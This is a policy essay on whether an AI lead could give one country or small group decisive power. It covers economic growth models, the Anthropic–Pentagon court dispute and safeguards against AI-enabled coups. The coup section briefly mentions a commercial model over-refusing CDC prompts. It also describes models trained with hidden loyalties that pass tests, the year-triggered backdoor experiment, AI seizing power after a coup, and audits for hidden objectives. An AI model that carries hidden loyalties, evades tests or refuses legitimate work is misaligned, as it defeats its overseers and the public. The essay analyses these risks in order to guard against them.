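A leading country could increase its share of world output if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this might happen after AGI, because more output would pay for more AI and robot labour, which would produce still more output. In its simple model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so output at time *t* is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. A country that began with 60% of world output would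 have 90% by the time its economy had grown 16-fold, because the rest of the world would have grown only 2.7-fold. The essay notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

In the same model, a country with only 25% of world output would fall behind if the countries producing the other 75% traded freely with one another, because together they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could bring the United States to that share, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

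The leading country could also claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. But a country that was already far ahead could use them to make a temporary lead permanent.

A single company would find it much harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, those nine doublings would take nine years.

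### Factories and followers

Factories take time to build, and growth in Binder's own model of the transition starts much more slowly than yearly doubling. Robots and the tools to make them are scarce, so electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If the leader's whole output followed that path, its share in the illustration would be only about 53% after six years.

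Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, studied what would limit robot production even if manufacturers had unlimited money. The world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing supplies of precision gears, which let small motors move heavy limbs, would allow about 500,000 a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even the higher figure would replace only a small part of their labour at first. These estimates are for an expansion managed by people, and superintelligent managers might find faster methods.

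These bottlenecks delay the economic route by years but don't block it. Binder argues that even tasks only people can do would not stop growth for long. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

The delay could still change which country comes out ahead. The United States could have the best AI but fall behind in building robots. According to Denain and Rivière, building a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West, though converting an existing car plant is quicker. Forethought considers it unclear which country would win an industrial explosion.

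Followers who copy the leader are a more serious problem for the argument, and Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to the economic route. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind, and in the table a three-month delay leaves the leader with 28% of world output. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are. For example, an American AI could tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany.

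To keep its advantage, the leading country's government would have to stop many of these sales, guard its secrets much more closely and accept lower income in the meantime. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc would then be dominant, and most of its members would still depend on the United States for AI.

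The technological route is less exposed to copying, because a project might release nothing for rivals to learn from during an intelligence explosion. Leaks could also become rarer if AI systems did most of the research and fewer people knew the important secrets. So rapid copying would defeat the argument if the leader kept selling its best AI, but might not defeat it if the leader stopped.

### Foreign chips and machines

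The leader may need other countries' help to stay ahead. The United States, for example, relies on Taiwan's chip factories and ASML's machines. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge notes that those machines could be used to cut any country off from advanced AI chips. Forethought thinks that threatening to withhold such supplies might even win other countries a copy of the leader's model weights. But *Challenges to Chokepoints* (2026) points out that nobody has tested how much influence middle powers can get from controlling these supplies.

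American dependence on Taiwanese chips is likely to shrink slowly. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. In AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026), former US Commerce Department official J. Travis Mosier predicts that a growing share of TSMC's production will move to Arizona while its "crown jewels" stay in Taiwan. The Stimson Center also expects Taiwan to make most of the advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

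The effect of an embargo would depend heavily on its timing, because it would cut off new chips but leave the installed ones running, and better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppliers acting together well before that could keep the leader from getting far ahead, but if they waited until it had superintelligence, they would probably only delay its expansion. Even ending all trade might not protect the suppliers by then. Forethought gives the example of a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which would still leave a country that had more than half of world output with more than half.

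### Nuclear weapons

A country seeking military dominance would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A rival with a secure second strike can retaliate with devastating force even after a nuclear attack, so even a much stronger country has to be careful. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could escape this threat by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defences that stop the surviving missiles.

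They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable soon. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose its major cities. The defender can hide mobile launchers under netting, build decoys or play recordings of submarine noise underwater, and none of this requires advanced AI. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a missile defence system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

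In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large AI lead could make missile defence cheaper than attack by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending costs more than attacking. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, the interceptor might cost $100,000, which would give the advantage to the country with the better AI. That country could also afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to find submarines.

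His estimate depends on AI cutting military costs by about 90%, and nobody has shown that it can do so for weapons that must work the first time. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would also be easy to see, giving rivals time to respond. Software is harder to watch, and Winter-Levy accepts that a sudden improvement in how AI analyses existing satellite and intelligence data could go unnoticed and leave a rival's forces exposed for a while. The danger is greatest if AI improves faster than other states can adapt, but even then a president would have to stake the country's survival on an untested system.

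For now, deterrence is the strongest objection to the idea that a lead in AI means complete domination. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, yet they have little success forcing it to do things it strongly opposes. If AI created a similar gap, China or Russia might be poor by comparison but still able to refuse demands that threatened their survival.

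Nuclear deterrence is much less useful against the economic route. A country can credibly threaten nuclear war when it faces invasion, but hardly when its share of world output falls by a few points each year. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons and would need an ally willing to risk war for them. For many, that ally is the United States, which is also the country most likely to lead in AI.

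## Who inside the country would hold the power?

If a lead in AI let the United States overrule other countries, the people making the decisions might be the president, the head of an agency such as the Pentagon, a company's chief executive or the few members of a governing board. Which of them decides matters to foreigners because much of the case for American control rests on courts, elections and a free press, which restrain some of these people much more than others.

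People with legal authority don't always have the power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. The board had the right to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, their threat to leave would have mattered much less.

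### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three mechanisms, each of which removes a check that depends on people.

The most direct way AI could help a leader seize power is by replacing the soldiers and officials a coup now depends on, who may refuse to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later said this was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI soldiers and officials built to obey one leader would carry out such orders without hesitation.

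Robot soldiers that could hold a capital city don't exist yet. But a coup needs far fewer soldiers than a war, and software could replace analysts, investigators and civil servants sooner than robots replace infantry.

Hidden loyalties are harder to spot. Someone with access to a model's training could teach it to serve a particular person while behaving normally for everyone else. The model would pass its tests, the army would install it, and it would act on the loyalty only when needed. If the model also helped train its successors, it could train the same loyalty into them. A human conspiracy on that scale would involve thousands of people, any of whom might expose it, but a hidden loyalty might need only one person who knew, which would remove that check.

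Some of what is needed to make an AI model loyal to one person already works in the laboratory. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be harder to build, because the model would have to work out what served that person in situations nobody had planned for.

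The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the best systems. A few people inside a company or a government could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion. Until now, anyone who wanted expert help had to hire people, and their opponents could hire equally good ones. That check disappears if one side has the equivalent of millions of top researchers while its opponents are limited to last year's model.

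A president and an AI company's chief executive would probably seize power in different ways. The president already commands the army, so he mainly needs subordinates who won't refuse his orders. A chief executive has no army, and would have to secretly make the AI systems that the army buys loyal to him, or first use exclusive access to advanced AI to gain influence. A safeguard against one of them may therefore do little against the other. For example, putting soldiers in charge of a company's data centres would restrain its chief executive but give the president more power.

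A participant in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a human coup attempt would make it easier for AI systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily ask other people to monitor it. On this view, safeguards against coups also protect against misaligned AI.

### One project or several

A country could supervise several competing companies or merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares how the two options would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

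Merging the projects would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could slow the companies down without a merger. A merger would also lose some benefits of competition, such as companies examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

Merging American AI projects into one could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling computing power should lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Pausing might also be politically harder, because the government would have justified the merger as a way to beat China.

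A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would be a more tempting target and might draw serious attacks earlier. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights away from weaker groups than from China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger reason to try.

The note finds that having one project rather than several makes the clearest difference to who holds power. With only one project, no other Western company would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing or the same reason to look for it. No competitor would force the project to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the White House, because a president has limited attention and can work much more closely with one project than with five.

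A government could try to copy the benefits of competition. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, publish the project's risk assessments, and forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But the people in charge could reverse these policies. Under competition, by contrast, a company that stops selling its best product loses customers to rivals, whatever its managers prefer.

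Forethought concludes that centralising is probably bad overall because it risks concentrating power, but calls the question very unclear. It also says no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

One good reply is that more projects mean more chances for somebody to build an unsafe system. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned AI, independently of the others. Then:

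- one project gives a risk of 5%
- three projects give 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%
- five projects give 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

In this illustration, the merged project would be safer unless it was more than four times as likely to fail as each of the five companies. The real difference in risk is probably smaller, because companies use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. But racing could also widen the difference by raising the risk at each company.

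Having more projects also means having more people who might try to seize power, since five projects have five leaders. But each leader would face four rivals with comparable AI, which is much of the reason for having several projects. It is less certain that rivals could also contain a misaligned system. The first reply would be much weaker if they could, but having several projects would look much worse if one careless release could do irreversible harm before anyone responded.

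Another reply is that power may become concentrated even without a merged project. An intelligence explosion could leave one company far ahead of the rest, and its chief executive would then have most of the advantages of a merged project with less public oversight. Marsh thinks the United States is still "fairly coup-resistant" and that much of the danger comes from laboratory leaders acting in secret, though he says this in passing and gives little evidence. He also warns that a government-led race makes it easier for leaders to claim they need exclusive access to models for strategic reasons.

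So the choice depends partly on whether one fears company heads or the president more. Involving the government is a sensible response to secretive company heads. If the president is the greater worry, it is better to have several companies that can refuse, provided that refusing has some effect.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one company, Anthropic, refused part of a request from the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one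 of the two lawsuits that followed.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

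Trump wrote that the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations and said "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans.

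Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not cover them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

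The government's argument is strong against a company that wants to approve each operation, but much weaker against one that declines to sell its product for two purposes, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

But the company's reply depends on those other vendors existing. If Anthropic had built the only superintelligence, its terms of service would have given unelected people a real veto, and if the government had owned it instead, no supplier could have refused. The dispute therefore gives Forethought some support, since having several suppliers lets elected officials keep the final say over the military without forcing any particular company to take part.

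### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal trial court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What was at issue | The ban across federal agencies, the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, and the label under a 2010 law | Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law |
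| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic and had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and due process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. The government had first suggested that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during military operations, but the evidence showed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model already in use. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government kept talking to the company about using its newer Mythos model. Lin granted a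 permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave the Pentagon much more discretion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach". Lin had noted that every advanced AI model is a black box in this sense, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than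 the others.

The Pentagon can thus keep removing Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work, but Lin's ruling forbids the much wider punishment. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the panel's ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The request was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

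The result is mixed as a test of the courts. They protected a company that had criticised the president, and the government obeyed. Lin's preliminary injunction came within about four weeks of Trump's order, which is quick for a court but slow if AI is improving from week to week. Anthropic could also afford to fight, with good lawyers and billions of dollars of revenue at stake, whereas a single engineer or a small supplier might have given in.

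The courts were weakest when the government invoked national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict. A president supervising the first superintelligence could make the same argument more strongly. And because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the courts have not decided whether he could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. That question matters more for single-country supervision, because a developer that loses a customer is still free to refuse the government's terms.

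### Congress, rivals and the other checks

Rival companies did little to restrain the government in this dispute. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Competing projects can restrain the head of a company, because each has a reason to expose the others. They restrain a president much less if he can take his business to whichever company sets the fewest conditions. He would be denied what he wanted only if every capable company refused, and then his complaint about an unelected veto would be more convincing.

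Unlike their companies, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They can object in public, though at some risk to their careers, because their employers still need them. That protection will shrink as AI systems take over the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing and fewer will be able to hurt it by resigning.

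Secrecy would weaken whistleblowing further. An engineer on a classified project who saw something wrong could report it to the intelligence committees in Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and the engineer would risk prosecution by going to a newspaper. In 2025 California gave some staff at leading AI companies legal protection when they report catastrophic risks, but a state has little authority over a federal project.

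The US states make an open seizure of power harder, but they have little influence over what a lawful president does with a lead in AI. They run elections, and their governors normally command the National Guard, though the president can take control of it. A would-be dictator in Washington would have to overcome 50 governments with their own police and courts.

In the dispute, the government itself relied on elections as the check. But elections come at fixed dates, and an intelligence explosion could begin and end between two of them. A president with exclusive access to the best AI might also use it in his party's next campaign, which could make the election least reliable when a check was most needed.

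Congress has the most formal power, since it controls money and can rewrite the procurement laws. It played a small part in the Anthropic case. Hegseth notified congressional committees, as the 2010 law required, but did not say in his letters what milder measures he had considered. Marsh points out that Congress moves slowly and that the science and commerce committees are already overburdened. Congress could have settled the original disagreement by legislating on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would have answered Anthropic's worry about gaps in the law and the Pentagon's worry about a private veto.

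### Proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend setting rules against using AI for coups, auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems. These measures are meant to restore some of the resistance that human subordinates provide.

A developer could train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including its own chief executive and the president. This would come closest to replacing the soldier who disobeys. The rule is hard to specify because a coup can look like a series of ordinary orders, most of which a president may be entitled to give. Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

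The D.C. Circuit's ruling is another obstacle to training models to refuse illegal orders. Anthropic's two bans were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing, yet the majority accepted the fear that the company might build restrictions into the model. A developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain military orders could face the same exclusion, even if the model refused only illegal ones. Such training would be much safer for developers if Congress required it of every supplier, because no company would then lose business by doing it.

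Anyone who holds the model's weights can try to train it to stop refusing, so the safeguard works only if no single person can change the model or run an altered copy.

A project could require separate groups to approve any change to its most powerful model, and give each group its own access to the training records. The groups might answer to the executive, Congress and the courts, and include some outside experts. Each group would also need to use the project's best model, because ordinary staff alone could not keep up with a project whose AI did years of work in a month. The government could also buy AI for its most important systems from more than one supplier, so that a loyalty hidden in one model would not affect every system.

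Under this arrangement, each new group with access to the weights gives spies another way to reach them, and members of the same party could still hold most of the seats. Harris and Harris want similar limits on any one person's control, but they also consider speed essential, and each required approval slows the project. A project could reduce that conflict by letting any one overseer stop the model but requiring several to approve changes to its loyalties or instructions.

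**Audits for hidden loyalties.** An auditor would try to find out whose interests a model really serves before anyone installs it. Ordinary testing is a poor way to do this because a model with a well-hidden loyalty would be built to pass. For example, the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new Claude model with prompts that resembled real tasks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

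Auditors do better when they have access to a model's weights and training data. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with that access found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The objective was fairly simple, and a skilled insider's work might be harder to find. Auditors will also increasingly depend on AI to examine AI, so they would need tools from a developer that the insider could not have reached.

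**A joint congressional committee.** Marsh proposes a joint committee with its own specialist staff and perhaps two years at first to investigate what the laboratories are doing and the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It could draw on members from both parties who already understand AI. Marsh sees a minor risk that the executive could use the government's added expertise to take control of the industry. The risk is smaller if the new expertise goes to Congress, which has no army or data centres of its own.

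Setting up the committee would be easier than retraining models or designing a new chain of command, and it could start at once. Its main weakness is that it could discover abuses but not stop them. To stop them, Congress would still have to pass a law, probably over a president's veto, or withhold money from a project that might by then be able to fund itself.

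## Whose consent would make such control legitimate?

Congress, American courts and rival companies might restrain an American AI project, but none of them is accountable to people in other countries. The United States has about 340 million of the world's slightly more than 8 billion people, or about 4%. About 155 million people, or 2% of humanity, voted in the 2024 presidential election, and just under 1% of humanity voted for the winner. If a president had the final say over the first superintelligence, nearly everyone affected would have had no part in choosing that president.

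### The right to rule

An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and perceived legitimacy if people widely believe that it does. Buchanan and Keohane note in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that disputes over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually about its right to rule, not about how many people accept it. Surveys can show whether foreigners would tolerate an American supervisor, but a supervisor could be popular and still have no right to its power, for instance if it had used AI to win people over.

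Philosophers usually treat a state's right to rule as domestic. Simmons, in *Legitimacy and Authority*, describes it as the right to make law for those in the state's jurisdiction, within moral limits, and to coerce them to comply. Control of superintelligence could give a government similar power over people outside its jurisdiction, so its authority over its own citizens doesn't settle whether that control is legitimate.

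Suppose an American supervisor ordered a laboratory in Brazil to stop training a model. The laboratory might stop because it agreed that the model was dangerous, or because it feared an attack. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the supervisor has a right to rule only if the laboratory also has a moral reason to comply, or at least not to obstruct others who comply, whatever it thinks of this order. Most arguments for a national project don't show that foreign laboratories have such a reason. If a lead would allow more time for safety work, that might justify building the project, but it wouldn't give the project authority over Brazil.

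Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree too much about justice to agree on a perfectly just institution, and if they refused to support imperfect ones, they would have no institutions for making the world more just.

### Consent

John Locke argued in 1689 that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. The teaching notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quote Simmons's modern account, in which consent is a deliberate, voluntary act that people understand as changing their rights and creating obligations. By that test, foreigners have not consented to American supervision of AI. A Kenyan who pays for an American chatbot owes the company money but has not given the US government any authority.

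Locke thought people could also consent tacitly, even by travelling on a country's roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to leave. Hume's example fits superintelligence even better than it fits the state, because an unhappy citizen can sometimes emigrate, but there may be nowhere a superintelligence cannot affect.

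Strict consent is a very demanding standard. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, points out that many native-born citizens never consented to their own state, so most Americans have not consented to the US government. Their votes, courts and constitutional rights partly make up for this, but foreigners would have almost none of these.

Governments could consent for their people by treaty, but Buchanan and Keohane doubt that this is enough. A dictator cannot pass on a right he doesn't have, and requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. The agreement of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy may be unable to refuse. Buchanan and Keohane were thinking of the WTO, because states lose a lot by staying out of it. A small country that had to choose between accepting the supervisor's authority and doing without superintelligence would be under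 much greater pressure. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights.

Consent also counts for less if the project seeks it late, when its AI may be persuasive enough to win almost anyone over. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. An adviser supplied by the project would offer little protection.

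To meet this standard, a supervisor would need other countries to agree before superintelligence exists, while they can still judge the terms and refuse. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would instead wait to make its offer until it was clearly going to win.

### Who is affected and who is bound

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the idea that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The political scientist Robert Dahl was reluctant to dismiss the idea that Latin Americans should vote in American elections, since American policy affects them so much.

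In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin took the principle much further. Who is affected depends on what voters decide, and what they decide depends on who may vote, so the principle seems circular. To avoid this, he included "anyone who might possibly be affected by any possible outcome" (quoted by Song). Nearly everyone in the world would then get a vote on nearly every decision.

Most decisions do not affect everyone in the world, but decisions about superintelligence very nearly do. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a project creates some risk of human extinction, she shares that risk.

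Some theorists would give people influence over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This is sensible for choosing the site of a data centre, which matters most to its neighbours. But when a decision could kill everyone, people's stakes are roughly equal, so Americans would get about 4% of the influence, in line with their share of the world's population.

The all-subjected principle covers fewer people, because it gives a say only to those whom a decision binds or coerces. A government that only supervised its own laboratories would affect foreigners without binding them. It would bind them once it forbade other countries to build superintelligence and threatened to enforce the ban. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states already bind foreigners abroad when they claim the right to prosecute anyone who plans terrorism or counterfeits their currency. American export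 rules that require a Taiwanese factory to get a licence are another example. A project that keeps its lead by stopping others would therefore owe those others a say under either principle.

Goodin's remedy is an extra tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected or bound has a vote. A purely national arrangement has no such tier. Under Goodin's proposal, existing governments would still decide purely local questions. Americans could go on regulating their own power stations and AI products, while the new tier decided whether anyone should train a system that might endanger everyone.

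Goodin would give each person one vote because people's stakes tend to even out over many issues. He accepts that stakes may not even out for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, and a body that dealt only with AI might have the same problem. The problem would matter less for decisions about survival, where people's stakes are equal.

Song thinks voting should stay within states. Democracy needs political equality, including equal rights and a real chance to influence decisions, and enough solidarity for people to listen to one another and share resources. States can provide these much better than a shifting worldwide electorate. Her argument is a strong objection to letting the whole world vote for the American president, but it gives little support to American control of everyone else. It relies on people elsewhere being able to govern themselves through their own states,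 and a supervisor able to overrule those states would weaken the self-government she wants to protect.

Defenders of a national project can also say that states routinely harm outsiders. States burn coal, change interest rates and keep nuclear weapons without asking their neighbours, and few people conclude that they have no right to govern. On this view, AI policy shouldn't be held to a standard that no other policy meets. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every cross-border effect requires a vote. However, other states can usually respond to a tariff with their own, or wait for the next government to remove it. They might be unable to respond to a decisive strategic advantage, or to undo later what the leading country did with it.

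The essay *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* rejects the argument that there should be a global democracy because decisions in one country affect people in others. Its reason is that countries do not yet depend on each other closely enough. That may be right about trade today, but it would be much harder to defend if one AI project could transform every economy and disarm every army.

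### Does it matter how many people have a say?

Forethought has a numerical argument for worrying less about the people left out. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Forethought uses this to defend a coalition of democracies against a global democracy, but a supporter of control by one country could make the same argument.

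The two steps start from different numbers. Going from a hundred million people to everyone is a gain of 1.9 orders of magnitude, nearly twice the figure given. The gain is one order of magnitude only if about 800 million people already have a say. The argument still holds after this correction, because the other step's gain of eight orders of magnitude is far larger than two.

| Who has a say | Number of people | Orders of magnitude above one ruler | Share of humanity |
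|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0 | Almost none |
| A committee | 10 | 1 | Almost none |
| Voters in the 2024 US presidential election | 155 million | 8.2 | 1.9% |
| All Americans | 340 million | 8.5 | 4.1% |
| A coalition of democracies, for illustration | 1 billion | 9.0 | 12% |
| Everyone alive | 8.2 billion | 9.9 | 100% |

On this measure, the United States alone gets 86% of the way from one ruler to all of humanity. Going from the United States to the coalition adds only about 0.5 orders of magnitude, while going from the coalition to the whole world adds about 0.9. The argument therefore gives even less reason to prefer Forethought's coalition to a single country than to prefer the whole world to the coalition. Forethought's main reason for the coalition, however, is that several governments could resist if one of them turned authoritarian.

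Counting this way assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of people represented is equally valuable. Giving a dictator nine equal partners would then be as valuable as going from representing 820 million people to representing everyone. History makes this hard to believe, because the measure implies that Britain was nearly democratic before any of its major electoral reforms. In the late eighteenth century, only about one British adult in twenty could vote, a figure Song takes from Dahl. Extending the vote to all adults was a gain of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about the same as going from all Americans to all of humanity.

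A logarithm is more plausible for moral diversity, which is what Forethought had in mind. The first few people added to a group bring many new views, and later ones mostly repeat them, so it matters a lot who the people are. A random sample of 10,000 people from the whole world would almost certainly include someone with any given view that one person in a thousand holds, since the chance of missing it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But a view common in Indonesia might have too few American supporters to affect a US election.

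People also want power over their own lives. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Here each extra bit of power is worth less to the person who holds it, which favours spreading power widely. As an illustration, suppose power is worth the square root of a person's share. If *n* people share it equally, the total value is *n* × √(1/*n*) = √*n*:

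- one ruler gives 1
- all Americans give √340 million ≈ 18,000
- everyone gives √8.2 billion ≈ 91,000

On this measure, stopping at one country achieves about a fifth of the possible value. The square root is as arbitrary as the logarithm, but comparing the two shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

Both formulas leave out the complaint of a person who is ruled without a say. A farmer in Bangladesh has the same complaint whether one foreigner or 340 million foreigners choose her ruler. Under the logarithm, the first person to join a sole ruler adds 0.3 of an order of magnitude, while the first foreigner to join all Americans adds about a billionth of one. The foreigner adds less only because she is counted later, and her claim is no weaker.

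The scores are also valid only if the people counted control the ruler. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and would score eight, though few members have any influence over its leaders. If an American president escaped the control of Congress and the courts, the American score would fall from 8.5 towards zero. The counting argument is therefore a much stronger reason to prevent rule by one person than to ignore foreigners.

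Forethought adds that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a democratic coalition. But people who want a strong leader at home may still object to a foreign one, so the survey doesn't show that they would vote for a world dictator.

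### Future people and other minds

No arrangement represents everyone with a stake. Forethought points out that most beings whose interests matter have not been born yet, and that others are animals or perhaps digital minds (AI systems with experiences or interests of their own). A worldwide vote would exclude all of them just as an American one would, so including all living people may look like a small improvement.

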